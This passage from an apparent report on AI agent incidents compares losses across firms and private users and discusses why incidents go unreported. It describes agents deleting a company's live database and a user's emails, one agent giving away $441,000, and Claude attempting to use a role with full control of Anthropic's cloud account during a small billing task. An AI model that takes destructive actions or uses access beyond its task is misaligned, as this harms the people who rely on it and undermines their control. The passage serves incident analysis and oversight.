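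Large firms are more newsworthy, but they also have more reason to keep quiet. Unnamed employees told the press about the Kiro outage, and a report by The Information made Meta's leak public. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the outage, so it might have stayed secret if no employee had talked. Crane and Lemkin, by contrast, publicly described accidents at their own companies.

Press interest increases the number of reported accidents at large firms, while secrecy reduces it, and there is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

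METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wants AI companies to record serious incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review the investigations (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). This would help with incidents at the most advanced AI companies, but it wouldn't cover an accident at an ordinary retailer or in somebody's home.

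A rise in reports is also hard to interpret. Incidents without an attacker in the collection by Wang and colleagues rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Agents may have become more dangerous, but many more people were using them, and journalists had learned to look for such incidents.

### The size of the losses

The cases show how large some losses were, but not how often each group has accidents. Most of the private users lost files that mattered mainly to them. The cryptocurrency transfer is an exception. It was not a small loss, and it's the only one in the table with a published monetary value, but one case can't show how many people give an agent access to that much money.

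The small firms lost the largest share of what they had. PocketOS's agent deleted the entire live database its business depended on, while Amazon says its outage affected one of hundreds of services in one of 39 regions. A single command can delete everything a company has if it is all kept in one place. SaaStr and PocketOS both recovered because backups existed, though PocketOS needed help from its hosting company.

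At the large firms, agents using the access they had did damage that was modest for companies of that size. The value at risk in Anthropic's near-miss is uncertain. If the deletions had stopped training on 500 chips that cost $3 an hour each and destroyed three hours of unsaved work, the lost computing would have been worth $4,500 (500 × 3 × $3). A week of unsaved work would have been worth $252,000. Even that is less than the $441,000 that one individual's agent gave away, though it leaves out the cost of delaying the company's research.

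The attack on Hugging Face was the most serious incident, but it has no published cost estimate either. Kumar and colleagues found too little information on financial losses, or on whether the damage was reversible, to analyse either. The average loss for each type of principal therefore cannot be calculated.

An accident also shows only part of what an agent could have reached. Yue's agent had access to every email in her inbox, not just the ones it deleted. At a large firm, the gap between the damage and the agent's access can be much greater. Claude's attempt to use a role with full control of Anthropic's cloud account could have worked only if its credentials were already very broad, and nobody would have learned this from the small billing task it was supposed to do.
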